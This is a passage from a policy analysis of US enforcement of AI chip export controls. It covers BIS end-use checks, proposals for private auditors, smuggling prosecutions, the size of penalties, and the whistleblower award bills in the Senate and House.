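For each check, an analyst in Washington picks a shipment, and BIS arranges a visit with the embassy, the foreign government or the company. An officer inspects the goods. The analyst writes up the result and suggests a rating, which a supervisor approves. If the rating is bad, the analyst puts the buyer on a watch list and, if there are signs of a violation, opens a lead for agents to investigate.

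Scheduling an inspection in advance gives a smuggler time to put the servers back, borrow some or invent an excuse. BIS often can't avoid giving notice, because its officers work on foreign territory and need cooperation to get in. Of the 676 Russia-related checks in 2022 and 2023, 94 ended as "unverified", for example because the buyer wouldn't cooperate.

From 2020 to 2024, BIS approved only 642 checks on shipments that had gone to China and Hong Kong, or one for every 14,600 of the 9.35 million exports, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The annual number rose from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023, then fell to 174 in 2024. Staffing changed much less, so BIS's priorities and China's willingness to admit inspectors probably explain more of the variation.

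The share of exports checked exaggerates the problem for chips, though, because a $3,000 instrument and a shipment of AI servers each count as one export. A visit costs about the same in either case. BIS never carried out 23 of the 642 checks, and the goods in those 23 were worth an average of $76,000, whereas the case of the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian data centre involved $120 million. BIS could therefore cover far more value with the same number of visits by checking large data centres. Grunewald thinks BIS does very few routine checks on AI chips.

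BIS also fails to act on some of the checks it completes. It left 99 checks open in its case system, some for more than four years, including the 23 that never happened. Its guidance gives analysts five days to submit a bad result and ten to submit a good one. Because analysts hadn't closed the other 76, BIS failed to open investigations after five of them and left Chinese companies off the watch list after 13. Managers didn't know about this until the inspector general told them, partly because the case system can't send reminders. BIS accepted the recommendations but disputed the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, pointing out that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement.

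The Commerce Department inspector general's audit of the Russia controls found the same weakness. BIS should have put the buyers in all 94 unverified checks on its watch list, but it had done so in only 60 cases when the inspector general asked. It then added another 19. One entry took 706 days. Seven of the 38 checks that found signs of a violation had not led to an investigation. BIS blamed a lack of oversight and the heavy workload at the height of the new sanctions.

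Fixing this would be unusually cost-effective. Those failed checks could have led to 94 watch-list entries instead of 60, a 57% increase, without any additional visits. BIS would have needed hundreds more visits to get the same increase that way. The fix would mostly require written procedures, supervisors who check that analysts follow them, and software that sends reminders. But the inspector general had already complained in 2020 that BIS was leaving checks open for years.

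BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. It had closed seven of the 290 Russia-related cases it opened during the period the inspector general reviewed. A budget increase this year might not produce many penalties until the 2030s. It could affect smugglers sooner if they see more inspectors, or if BIS blocks their next purchase while it investigates the last one.

Nobody knows how much smuggling the checks prevent. The inspector general concluded that BIS has no real way to measure their effect on compliance. BIS could find out more by choosing a small share of its checks at random each year. The violation rate in those checks would show whether diversion was rising or falling, which the results of targeted checks can't show.

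### Better software

Analysts choose which shipments to check by searching millions of records, mostly by hand. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, written after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, reported that analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel, and that the main government databases often crashed. It argued that modest spending on modern tools could make each analyst 5 to 10 times more productive.

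The claim is plausible for some tasks. CSIS gives the example of a company in Eastern Europe that claims to make tractors but shares a phone number with a firm that sells engines to Russia's armed forces. Modern software could spot the match automatically, while an analyst with a spreadsheet might need hours to find it or might never think to look. But the 5-to-10-fold figure is a forecast. CSIS based its cost estimate on comparable projects at other agencies and didn't test the tools on BIS's own work.

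Faster analysis also won't produce an equal increase in enforcement. Suppose analysts find 1,500 suspicious buyers a year and officers can visit 1,500. If new software lets the analysts find 7,500, the officers can still visit only 1,500. CSIS noted that analysts were already finding more than enough targets to occupy the existing staff. It therefore proposed spending $25 million a year on technology for five years, plus $18.4 million a year on 48 more enforcement posts and $1.2 million on secure office space.

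If the number of visits stays fixed, the benefit comes from choosing better ones. About 20% of the Russia-related checks ended with an unfavourable or unverified rating. Perfect targeting would raise that to 100%, so the tools could at most increase the problems found per visit fivefold. The maximum gain is larger for clear signs of a violation, which officers found in only 6% of checks. No software would get close to perfect targeting, but even doubling the success rate would have the same effect as doubling the number of officers.

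BIS seems to have bought little of this so far. It told GAO that it had made incremental improvements as its resources allowed, and its 2025 budget request included $3.5 million to begin a broader modernisation. For 2026, Congress approved an increase of $44 million, almost exactly the $44.6 million a year that CSIS had recommended. But BIS's request for that year described its proposed increases in terms of agents, overseas officers and engineers, and included no separate programme for data tools.

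In its May 2026 audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General described much the same conditions as CSIS had. Analysts still relied on manual searches and spreadsheets, and their case system couldn't combine data from different sources or suggest shipments to check. Some analysts looked at transactions from the past year, while others went back five years. Most of those interviewed didn't know about or use the official targeting guide, a problem that would have cost nothing to fix. BIS now says it plans to overhaul its systems.

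### Paying private firms to inspect

Export auditors are private firms that importers would pay to do the checking, to make up for BIS's limited capacity. Under Grunewald's proposal, BIS would approve each accredited firm's inspection plan and penalise firms that didn't follow theirs. The auditors could be large accountancy firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, chip manufacturers, or new businesses.

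For AI chips, an auditor would visit a data centre, count the servers and pick a few at random for a closer look. Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. He puts the cost at $2.5 million a year, or about 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so each one would cost about $3,000, which is within the range that BIS's own checks suggest. An importer would pay $2.50 per chip per year. The percentage implies a price of $50,000 per chip. At the $33,000 price from the earlier server example, the cost would be 0.008% of the chip's price, which is still tiny.

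The 95% figure is more fragile, because it depends on how many buildings the chips are in. Suppose that a million chips are spread evenly across a number of sites, and that auditors choose a site at random for each visit. If they make an average of *v* visits per site in six months, the chance that any particular site gets at least one is about

1 − e^(−*v*)

which reaches 95% when *v* is 3. At 70 visits a month, auditors make 420 in six months, so they can visit 140 sites three times each on average. A million chips in 140 sites is about 7,100 per site. If the sites are smaller, the same budget buys much less:

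| Chips per site | Number of sites | Chance of a visit within six months, at 70 visits a month | Visits a year needed for 95% | Cost a year at $3,000 a visit | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,100 | 140 | 95% | 840 | $2.5m | $2.50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 34% | 6,000 | $18m | $18 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4% | 60,000 | $180m | $180 |
| 8 | 125,000 | 0.3% | 750,000 | $2.25bn | $2,250 |

For sites with 100 chips or more, audits would still cost less than 0.4% of the price of a $50,000 chip, so Grunewald is right that importers could easily afford them. Finding enough qualified people for 60,000 visits a year would be the greater problem. For an owner with a single eight-chip server, audits would cost 4.5% of the purchase price every year, and remote checks would make more sense.

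In practice, chips are spread unevenly, with many of them in a few huge data centres. Grunewald deals with this by having auditors visit larger sites more often. That works well for a randomly chosen chip, which is probably in a large data centre, but smugglers don't choose sites at random. If auditors visit sites in proportion to their size, a site with 2,400 chips has a 64% chance of a visit within six months, while a site with one eight-chip server has a 0.3% chance. Smugglers would therefore have good reason to buy through many small companies.

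This would still make diversion harder, because moving 2,400 chips through sites with eight chips each would take 300 shell companies or addresses, all with plausible stories. BIS could also set a minimum inspection rate for small and newly founded buyers, which would catch some of these shell companies at a modest cost. The 95% is best understood as the chance of detecting diversion from large data centres, since detection is much less likely elsewhere.

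Timing also limits what audits can achieve. In the Malaysian case, an auditor who came before the 2,400 chips left would have found nothing wrong, and one who came afterwards would have been too late to get them back. An audit that discovers diversion after three months deters a data centre operator who wants to buy more chips next year, but it does less to deter a shell company set up for one order.

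The auditors also need to detect missing servers, which an operator could replace with cheap lookalikes. If 10% of the servers were fake, an auditor who examined 10 at random would have a 65% chance of finding at least one fake, and would need to examine 29 to raise that to 95%. Checking only "a small number", as Grunewald suggests, would be enough to detect large-scale substitution but could easily miss a few fakes.

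### Access to the site

An auditor has one clear advantage over a BIS officer, because the importer would have to let the auditor in as a condition of getting the chips and could agree in advance to unannounced visits. If the importer refused, BIS could act on that alone. Local governments could still object to foreign-accredited inspectors, and China might forbid its companies to admit them.

BIS would need a legal basis to impose this condition. Grunewald suggests writing it into export licences, or creating a licence exception, which would let companies export without an individual licence if they used an approved auditor. Until recently, neither option would have covered most shipments to Southeast Asia, because they didn't need a licence. The November 2026 rule changed that for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It excludes many transactions with companies headquartered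 in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster, so those would need a separate requirement. Chips already in those countries when the rule took effect might also need one, unless someone moves or resells them.

The rule also gives BIS more to do because, as Morrison Foerster point out, more licensed trade means more licence conditions to monitor. Auditors could take on some of this work, but BIS would have to build the system first. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that no accreditation scheme for them exists yet. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three people could set one up in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could then run it.

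At $470,000 per post, a staff of that size would cost the government $2.8 million to $6.6 million a year, rather than the $1.8 million to $4.2 million implied by CNAS's figure. For a million chips, this isn't obviously cheaper than using government inspectors. Seven export control officers, each making 120 visits a year, could do all 840 inspections for about $4.6 million, plus the cost of analysts to support them. The case for private auditors gets stronger as the number of chips grows. With ten million chips in similar data centres, BIS would need 70 officers, whereas the auditor programme might need few additional staff, and importers would pay for the rest.

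### Who the auditor works for

Under this system, importers choose and pay the auditors who inspect them. An importer with something to hide would look for a lenient firm, and a firm that wanted more business might inspect less carefully. Grunewald expects competition to make audits cheaper and better, but it could also make them less strict. BIS could reduce the problem by assigning auditors to importers, or by collecting the fees and paying the auditors from a common fund.

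Manufacturers know their own products and could inspect them cheaply, but they would be a particularly awkward choice of inspector because they may lose a customer each time they report a diversion. The broker in Malaysia apparently expected to satisfy Nvidia's inspectors.

BIS could also repeat some of the inspections. If it chose 5% of the audited sites at random and sent its own officers soon after the audits, it would make 42 visits a year for a million chips, about a third of one officer's work. An auditor who falsified one report would probably not be caught, but one who falsified 20 would have a 64% chance of having at least one rechecked, and one who falsified 45 would have a 90% chance.

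The penalty would also be easier to enforce than most, because a large inspection company can't disappear when BIS tries to fine it, as a shell company in Malaysia can. The inspection company would also risk losing its accreditation and all the fees that came with it.

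## Investigations, prosecutions and penalties

When an inspector finds that servers are missing, investigators still have to work out who moved them, prove it, and get hold of the person, the goods or the money before they can penalize the smuggler. This usually takes years, and it works much better against large manufacturers than against the people who smuggle chips.

### From a lead to a penalty

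Leads come from BIS's own analysts, end-use checks, tips, companies that report themselves and occasionally outside researchers. Investigators can then ask the seller for its records, which should show who ordered the goods, who paid and where they went. BIS may also visit the buyer. These steps can be quick once they start. In the Megaspeed investigation, BIS asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police the next month, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). But BIS had opened the investigation in 2024, at least four months before it asked for the records.

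If a company or bank won't hand over documents, BIS can subpoena them, but for evidence abroad it depends on the foreign government.

The government then chooses a civil case, a criminal case or both. The choice depends mainly on what investigators can prove the company knew, but also on how it behaved afterwards. The German manufacturer Bosch reported its own sales to Huawei and paid a civil penalty of about $36 million in June 2026. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, citing Bosch's disclosure and cooperation, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

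Civil cases rarely go to a hearing. All ten civil fines that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed for export violations in fiscal 2025 came from settlements, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Most investigations end with something milder than a fine, and BIS sent 455 warning letters that year. Its investigations also led to 65 criminal convictions, many for smuggling guns or aircraft parts.

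The staff time for each stage isn't known, but BIS's workload figures give a rough average for a whole case. An agent with 23 open cases can spend a little over two weeks a year on each. Over the four to five years that BIS typically takes to close a case, that adds up to about ten weeks of work, which costs about $90,000 at $470,000 per post per year.

This average includes many simple cases, and a large smuggling investigation must cost far more. It also leaves out prosecutors and FBI agents, whom other agencies pay. Still, if a typical case needs only ten weeks of an agent's time, most of the delay is waiting. Hiring more agents would shorten the wait caused by agents being busy with other cases, but wouldn't make foreign governments reply faster.

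### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper shows how fast a case can move when investigators get a good tip. Alan Hsu, a Texas businessman, used his company Hao Global to buy Nvidia chips from the computer maker Lenovo. His first order, in October 2024, was for 60 circuit boards that could each hold eight H100s. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that they were for an American customer, according to The Wire China. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Lenovo said Hsu had deceived it, and the court documents don't suggest it took part in the scheme.

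Hsu's second order was for 2,400 chips, costing $55.6 million. In February 2025, BIS agents in Atlanta detained the first instalment of 32 boards, which would have held about 250 chips. The smugglers then changed their route, sending chips to warehouses around New York, where workers relabelled them for export to Canada.

In early May, someone told investigators about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS had an undercover agent there two days later, and soon afterwards agents quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had stolen the chips and offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom. They sent a team to inspect the goods, paid the ransom into a government-controlled account, and returned with three trucks to collect the chips, which BIS detained.

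Hsu and his company pleaded guilty that October, about five months after the tip. By December, agents had arrested Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who have pleaded not guilty. The government had also seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Covering Katy News reported that Hsu faced up to ten years in prison on the smuggling charge, but that he had agreed to cooperate and could receive a shorter sentence.

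BIS had detained one of the ring's shipments in February, but the ring kept operating until somebody reported the warehouse in May. The seizure also lost some of its value when the rules changed. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s, and on the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

### Larger and slower cases

The case against people linked to Supermicro is much larger. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder, executive and director of Supermicro. On 8 December, prosecutors announced charges against another man, Shuwei Shao, and alleged that some of the diversion was for Megaspeed and its customers (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In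 Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). It is less clear how investigators first learned of the scheme.

In October 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. He allegedly used false paperwork and sent the servers through third countries, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The alleged exports took place in 2023 and 2024, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026), so the chips could have been in use in China for roughly two years before the arrest.

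The Janford Realtor case in Florida was smaller, but investigators stopped a larger share of the exports. The conspirators allegedly sent 400 A100s to China in two shipments. Law enforcement disrupted the next two, which would have included 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s, the Department of Justice said.

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, puts the combined value of these four cases at about $974 million. For the Supermicro case, that figure includes only the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say reached China; counting the full $2.5 billion would bring the total to almost $3 billion. The Supermicro case accounts for more than half of either total.

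### TSMC and Huawei

In 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei product and traced dies inside it to TSMC, which had made them for a Chinese design company called Sophgo. The teardown cost the government nothing and uncovered production on a far larger scale than the smuggling in Operation Gatekeeper, but it came too late to recover the dies. Teardowns also can't detect smuggled Nvidia chips, since finding an Nvidia chip inside an Nvidia server doesn't show how the server got to China.

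BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. That April, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. BIS's annual report lists no penalty against TSMC in fiscal 2025 and doesn't include TSMC among the major cases it describes from early 2026. Difficulty collecting a fine probably doesn't explain the delay, since TSMC has a factory in Arizona and many American customers.

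### What companies have paid

The largest recent penalties were for selling chipmaking machines and design tools to restricted Chinese organisations, not for smuggling AI chips. The table shows several of these settlements and two smaller ones that illustrate how much fines vary.

| Company | Date | What it exported | Value of exports | Civil penalty | Penalty as a multiple of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
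| Applied Materials | Feb 2026 | Chipmaking machines to SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer | about $126m | $252.5m | 2.0 |
| Cadence | July 2025 | Chip design tools to a Chinese military university | $45.3m | $95.3m | 2.1 |
| Bosch | June 2026 | Sensors and software to Huawei | – | $36m | – |
| Haas Automation | Jan 2025 | Machine parts to listed firms in Russia and China | $0.03m | $1.5m | 51 |
| GlobalFoundries | Nov 2024 | Silicon wafers to a listed Chinese firm | $17.1m | $0.5m | 0.03 |

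BIS charged Applied Materials the legal maximum of twice the transaction value, so the value for Applied Materials is half of its penalty. Haas could be fined 51 times the value because the law also allows a fixed sum for each violation, and BIS counted 42 violations. GlobalFoundries disclosed its own mistake and paid about 3% of the value. Smuggling calculations that assume a fine of twice the shipment's value therefore use a figure that BIS applies only in some cases.

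The Applied Materials case also shows why a large company might take the risk. BIS told the company by letter in September 2020 that it needed a licence to sell certain items to SMIC. The company worried that waiting for one could put $1 billion a year of business at risk, according to Kharon. It moved part of its assembly to South Korea and wrongly concluded that the machines no longer needed a US licence. It settled more than five years after the letter, for about a quarter of the annual business it had feared losing.

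### The eighteen-fold increase

In their November 2026 statement, the two departments said that they had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Those defendants may not all be convicted. The departments also said that penalties across all export control cases, including those unrelated to chips, had increased eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration.

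The eighteen-fold figure compares about $324 million in penalties in 2025 with about $16 million in 2024, although these rounded amounts give a ratio of 20. The 2024 total was unusually low. In April 2023, also under Biden, BIS fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million. BIS usually takes four to five years to close a case, so many of the 2025 penalties probably came from investigations that began before Trump returned to office.

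Two cases account for most of the 2025 total. Cadence received a civil penalty of $95.3 million and a criminal fine of $78.5 million. Hansen Helicopters and John Walker received fines and a forfeiture order worth about $75 million in a case about aircraft fraud and unlicensed mechanics. If BIS counted these penalties at face value, they add up to $249 million, or 77% of the total. The remaining $75 million is still nearly five times the 2024 total, but much less than eighteen times.

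BIS describes the 2025 sum as penalties "imposed" and the 2024 sum as penalties "collected", which would make the comparison even less fair. But elsewhere in the same report it lists $10 million of the 2024 sum as imposed, so this may just be careless wording. Measured by indictments, enforcement activity grew more modestly, by 45%, from 112 to 162.

### Imposed, suspended and collected

BIS's penalty totals include money that companies may never have to pay. In fiscal 2025, BIS imposed $108.1 million in civil penalties and suspended $49.2 million of that, or 45%. Almost all of the suspended amount came from Cadence, which had half of its penalty suspended until it paid its criminal penalty. Another company could credit a $0.4 million payment to the Treasury Department against its penalty. That left about $58.5 million due to BIS.

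Suspending a penalty can be sensible, because it gives a company a reason to meet the other terms of its settlement and can stop two agencies from charging twice for the same conduct. But it also means that the sum of the headline figures overstates what companies pay. Cadence's civil penalty and criminal fine total $174 million, but Miller & Chevalier put the company's combined penalties and forfeitures at $140 million, so at least $34 million of the headline amount was never due.

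BIS's report doesn't give a separate figure for money received in 2025. Large companies almost certainly pay what they owe, but orders against individuals are less reliable. With a $70 million forfeiture order like the one against Walker, the government can collect only what it can find, and Walker was also sentenced to almost 34 years in prison.

The surest way to collect from smugglers is to seize their goods or cash before anyone can move them. BIS's 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal 2025 may therefore have hurt smugglers more than its fines did. None of the convictions or civil penalties BIS lists for that year involved smuggled AI chips, although a court had sealed two of the sentences.

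### Why a shell company can ignore a fine

If BIS discovered that an American manufacturer had made an illegal $100 million shipment and imposed the maximum fine of $200 million, the manufacturer would have to pay, because a court could seize its bank accounts and property. BIS could also deny its export privileges, which might cost it far more than the fine.

A foreign shell company might have $1 million in the bank, or nothing. Its owners can abandon it and register another, and American authorities would need a foreign government's help to seize what is left. The authorities might therefore collect less than 1% of a fine.

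Even shell companies in the United States can be nearly worthless by the time the authorities reach them. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in the Gatekeeper case, said that Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources", according to Dennis. Yet Hsu and the company had received more than $50 million from China. A company like this soon passes its money on to suppliers, so little is left to pay a fine imposed a year later.

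CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* points to pending legislation that could raise fines further. Higher fines could make manufacturers more careful, but they would do almost nothing to deter shell companies because, as the earlier deterrence calculation showed, a fine that nobody can collect adds nothing to a smuggler's expected loss.

Prison is a more serious threat to smugglers who live in the United States. The 65 convictions in fiscal 2025 led to 2,668 months in prison, an average of 41 months each, though the average includes drug and firearms cases. Lin Chen got four months in prison and a $5,000 fine for a crime that involved sending chipmaking equipment to a listed Chinese company. Buyers in Shenzhen or Hong Kong face little risk of prison as long as they stay there.

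The government could instead put more pressure on the manufacturers and distributors that supply the shell companies, since these firms can pay penalties. In 2024, staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended charging companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to investigate red flags. They also wanted BIS to specify what a company's compliance programme must contain.

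BIS took a step in this direction when it alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" that its customer was an alias for the military university, and that the warning signs should have led the company to investigate further. If BIS applied the same reasoning to server sales, a distributor would have a much stronger incentive to check whether a small trading company really had a customer for 2,400 chips.

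### Do smugglers just start again?

CSIS's *From Reaction to Strategy* compares export enforcement to a game of "whack-a-mole", in which smuggling networks re-form faster than the authorities can deal with them. If this is right, even a successful prosecution might barely affect the number of chips that reach China.

Operation Gatekeeper gives the objection some support. After losing the shipment in Atlanta, the ring found new warehouses, invented a brand and resumed shipping within about three months. Most people who buy and resell smuggled chips are also still in business. Estimates of the number of sellers in China start at 38, whereas there are 17 defendants, several of whom lived in the United States.

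But delay has some value too. The Gatekeeper ring allegedly exported or tried to export about 7,000 chips in eight months, or about 875 a month. If another ring took three months to replace it, the arrests would have blocked about 2,600 chips, in addition to those that agents seized. If it took one month, they would have blocked about 875, and if existing smugglers had the spare capacity to fill the gap at once, the arrests would have blocked none.

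The growth in smuggling from 2024 to 2025 doesn't show whether prosecutions deter smugglers, because prosecutors announced most of the major cases from November 2025 onwards, too late to have much effect on that year's total. Estimates for 2026 will be a better test, although the government has also begun to license exports of some chips to China, which should also reduce smuggling.

There is better evidence that investigations change what manufacturers do. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after BIS asked for its sales records and long before prosecutors filed any related charges. The timing suggests that the request influenced Nvidia, though it might have acted for other reasons. If it did, a records request, which costs BIS very little, helped cut off a customer that had imported at least 136,000 GPUs.

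According to Torres Trade Law, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, says that too many companies used to see export controls as "a cost of doing business" and that this has changed dramatically, but he has an obvious interest in saying so. Bosch's decision to report itself is more persuasive evidence because it cost the company $36 million, but it is only one company. Careful manufacturers may also find it harder to check their customers. A lawyer who spoke to Kharon expects Chinese distributors to become less willing to name their end users, because Beijing has told businesses to ignore some US sanctions.

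Critics of prosecution also suggest ways to act before the chips leave. CSIS proposes limiting sales to certified sellers and having approved freight companies report any shipment that doesn't arrive on time. A new shell company would then need approval before it could buy anything, so replacing one would be slower and more expensive. Chung (2025), in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, proposes lending BIS about ten intelligence staff to map smuggling networks. He says this wouldn't need new funding, but the staff would have to give up other work, and their time would be worth about $4.7 million a year at BIS's cost per post.

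These proposals would work better alongside prosecutions than in place of them, because a certified seller has more reason to follow the rules if breaking them can lead to prison.

### Penalties per dollar

The ratio of penalties to BIS's enforcement budget varies widely with the year and the cases included. In the table, the 2025 enforcement budget is assumed to be the same as in 2024, since BIS's total budget didn't change. The ratios are approximate because they compare calendar-year penalties with fiscal-year budgets.

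| Penalties counted | Penalties | Enforcement budget | Penalties per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, all | $16m | $86m | $0.19 |
| 2025, all | $324m | $86m | $3.80 |
| 2025, without Cadence and the helicopter case | $75m | $86m | $0.90 |
| 2026, Applied Materials and Bosch only | $289m | $122m | $2.40 |

The ratio for 2025 is about 20 times the ratio for 2024 because a few large settlements happened to fall in 2025, so the increase doesn't measure a change in the effectiveness of BIS's agents. The ratios also leave out what the Justice Department, the FBI and other agencies spent on the same cases.

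Even an accurate ratio would be a poor measure of how much diversion BIS prevents. The helicopter case raised about $75 million and kept no AI chips out of China. When BIS detained the 32 boards in Atlanta, it stopped about 250 chips without imposing a fine. An agency trying to maximise revenue would pursue large companies for old mistakes, because those companies can pay, and would spend little time on shell companies, even those moving thousands of chips a month.

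The number of chips kept from buyers is a better measure, although estimating it takes some guesswork. Suppose $40 million of the $50 million seized in Operation Gatekeeper was hardware. The ring's chips cost about $23,000 each, so this would be about 1,750 chips. If the case took ten person-years of work by investigators and prosecutors, at $470,000 per person-year, it cost $4.7 million, or about $2,700 per chip seized. Also counting the 2,600 chips from a three-month delay would lower this to about $1,100 per chip. If the arrests caused no delay and buyers replaced half of the seized chips through other smugglers, the cost would rise to about $5,400 per chip.

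## Whistleblower awards

A tip led BIS agents to the chips in the New Jersey warehouse. People who move or install servers may know about diversion long before BIS does, but BIS has no award programme of its own to encourage them to report it. In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create one. Fines on violators would pay for the awards and the staff, so supporters expect the programme to cover its own costs.

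### What the Senate passed

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as passed on 20 May 2026, would give the Commerce Secretary 120 days to set up the programme and a secure website for reports. The vote was unanimous, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

Any individual could report a violation, including people who aren't US citizens. The Act excludes federal employees acting within their duties and individuals on three US blacklists, including the Entity List. An engineer at Huawei could still qualify, because Huawei is on the list and the engineer isn't. Companies can't claim awards, but the people at TechInsights who traced Huawei's dies to TSMC might have qualified, since the information can come from a person's own analysis.

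The information has to be new to BIS, and the whistleblower has to volunteer it before an official asks. People can report anonymously, directly or through a lawyer, though BIS may require a name before it pays an award. After receiving a report, BIS has 60 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, BIS must open a formal investigation, and it must update the whistleblower at least every 90 days.

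An award is between 10% and 30% of the fine that the government collects. The Secretary chooses the percentage based on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. There is no minimum fine. Under the Act, the Secretary "may" pay an award but does not have to, so a whistleblower who meets every condition could still get nothing.

The awards also leave out forfeitures, which matter a lot in smuggling cases. The Act describes the programme as rewarding information that leads to fines or to the forfeiture of property, but its rules on eligibility and award size mention only fines. If a tip led agents to seize $50 million worth of chips from a shell company that couldn't pay a fine, the whistleblower would apparently receive nothing.

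The Act normally bars awards for information that people obtained as directors or partners handling a company's internal reports of violations, as employees of firms that carry out its compliance or internal audits, or through certain accounting work. This would probably exclude the staff of export auditors, who would be among those most likely to notice missing servers. The Act also disqualifies information obtained by committing a crime.

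These restrictions have three exceptions. BIS can still pay people who reasonably believed they had to report to prevent significant financial harm, or that the company was obstructing an investigation. It can also pay people who told a supervisor or senior compliance officer at least 120 days earlier. The exceptions apply even to information obtained through a crime, which may be too broad, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief* on the bill.

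Employers may not dismiss, demote, threaten or harass whistleblowers for reporting. A worker who suffers retaliation can sue in federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs, usually within six years. But the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Secretary, which could exclude a worker who has told only their employer. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a similar definition in securities law excludes such workers.

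### The House version

Representatives Tom Kean and Julie Johnson introduced a House version in December 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). In June, Kean also offered the programme as an amendment, apparently to the annual defence bill. Kean's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) differs from the Senate's text in several ways that would matter to a whistleblower:

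| | Senate text | Kean's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fine that qualifies | No minimum | More than $1 million |
| If the whistleblower meets the conditions | BIS may pay | BIS must pay |
| If the employer tells BIS first | Whistleblower may lose the award | Whistleblower can still qualify as the original source |
| Workers who report only to their employer | Protection uncertain | Protected |
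| Money the fund can keep at the end of the year | Enough for outstanding awards | At least $100 million |

The threshold would exclude GlobalFoundries' $0.5 million penalty, for which the Senate's text would allow an award of up to $150,000. Kean's version would probably still attract more reports of large violations, because a person risking their career would have a right to be paid.

The programme can advance without a separate House vote, since Congress often attaches such measures to the defence bill. On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of that bill with three chip-related measures in it, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). If whistleblower awards are among the three, they could become law with the rest of the bill. Otherwise, the House would have to pass the Senate's text,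 or both chambers would have to agree on a different text.

### How much a tip would earn

Supporters of the bill use the example of 10,000 smuggled chips worth $400 million. The maximum fine is twice the chips' value, or $800 million. The whistleblower could receive up to 30% of that, $240 million, which would leave $560 million for the government.

This is correct as arithmetic, but it assumes that BIS imposes the maximum fine and collects all of it. The cases in the last section suggest some other outcomes for the same 10,000 chips:

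| Outcome | Fine | Collected | Award at 10% | Award at 30% | Left after a 30% award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, paid in full | $800m | $800m | $80m | $240m | $560m |
| Maximum fine, half suspended | $800m | $400m | $40m | $120m | $280m |
| Fine of 3% of the value, paid in full | $12m | $12m | $1.2m | $3.6m | $8.4m |
| Maximum fine on a shell company with $1 million | $800m | $1m | $0.1m | $0.3m | $0.7m |

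The largest possible award is 800 times the one in the last row, even though smugglers moved the same number of chips in both cases. The awards differ because of who broke the rules, since shell companies can often avoid paying fines.

A potential whistleblower also has to consider the chance that BIS never imposes a fine. Suppose a warehouse worker knows about a $10 million shipment and thinks reporting it has a 10% chance of leading to the maximum fine of $20 million. If the violator is a large distributor, the award would be $2 million to $6 million, and its expected value would be $200,000 to $600,000. If the violator is a shell company with $1 million, the expected value falls to between $10,000 and $30,000. Many people wouldn't risk their job for that amount, especially since they would probably wait four or five years for any award.

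### When the fund runs dry

The Act would put fines into an Export Compliance Accountability Fund. The money would first pay for awards and the costs of reading and investigating tips and running the website. Once BIS had paid all outstanding awards, it could also spend the money on other export enforcement. At the end of each year, anything left would go to the Treasury, except the amount BIS estimated it still owed to whistleblowers.

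Awards alone can't empty the fund, because an award is never more than 30% of the fine that BIS deposits, but the cost of reviewing and investigating tips can. If BIS received 1,000 tips a year and spent eight hours reading and checking each one, it would need about 4.4 full-time staff, at a cost of $2.1 million ($470,000 per post). If 10% of the tips were credible, BIS would also have to open 100 investigations, which would cost another $9 million at the earlier average of $90,000 per case. The programme would therefore cost about $11 million a year before awards.

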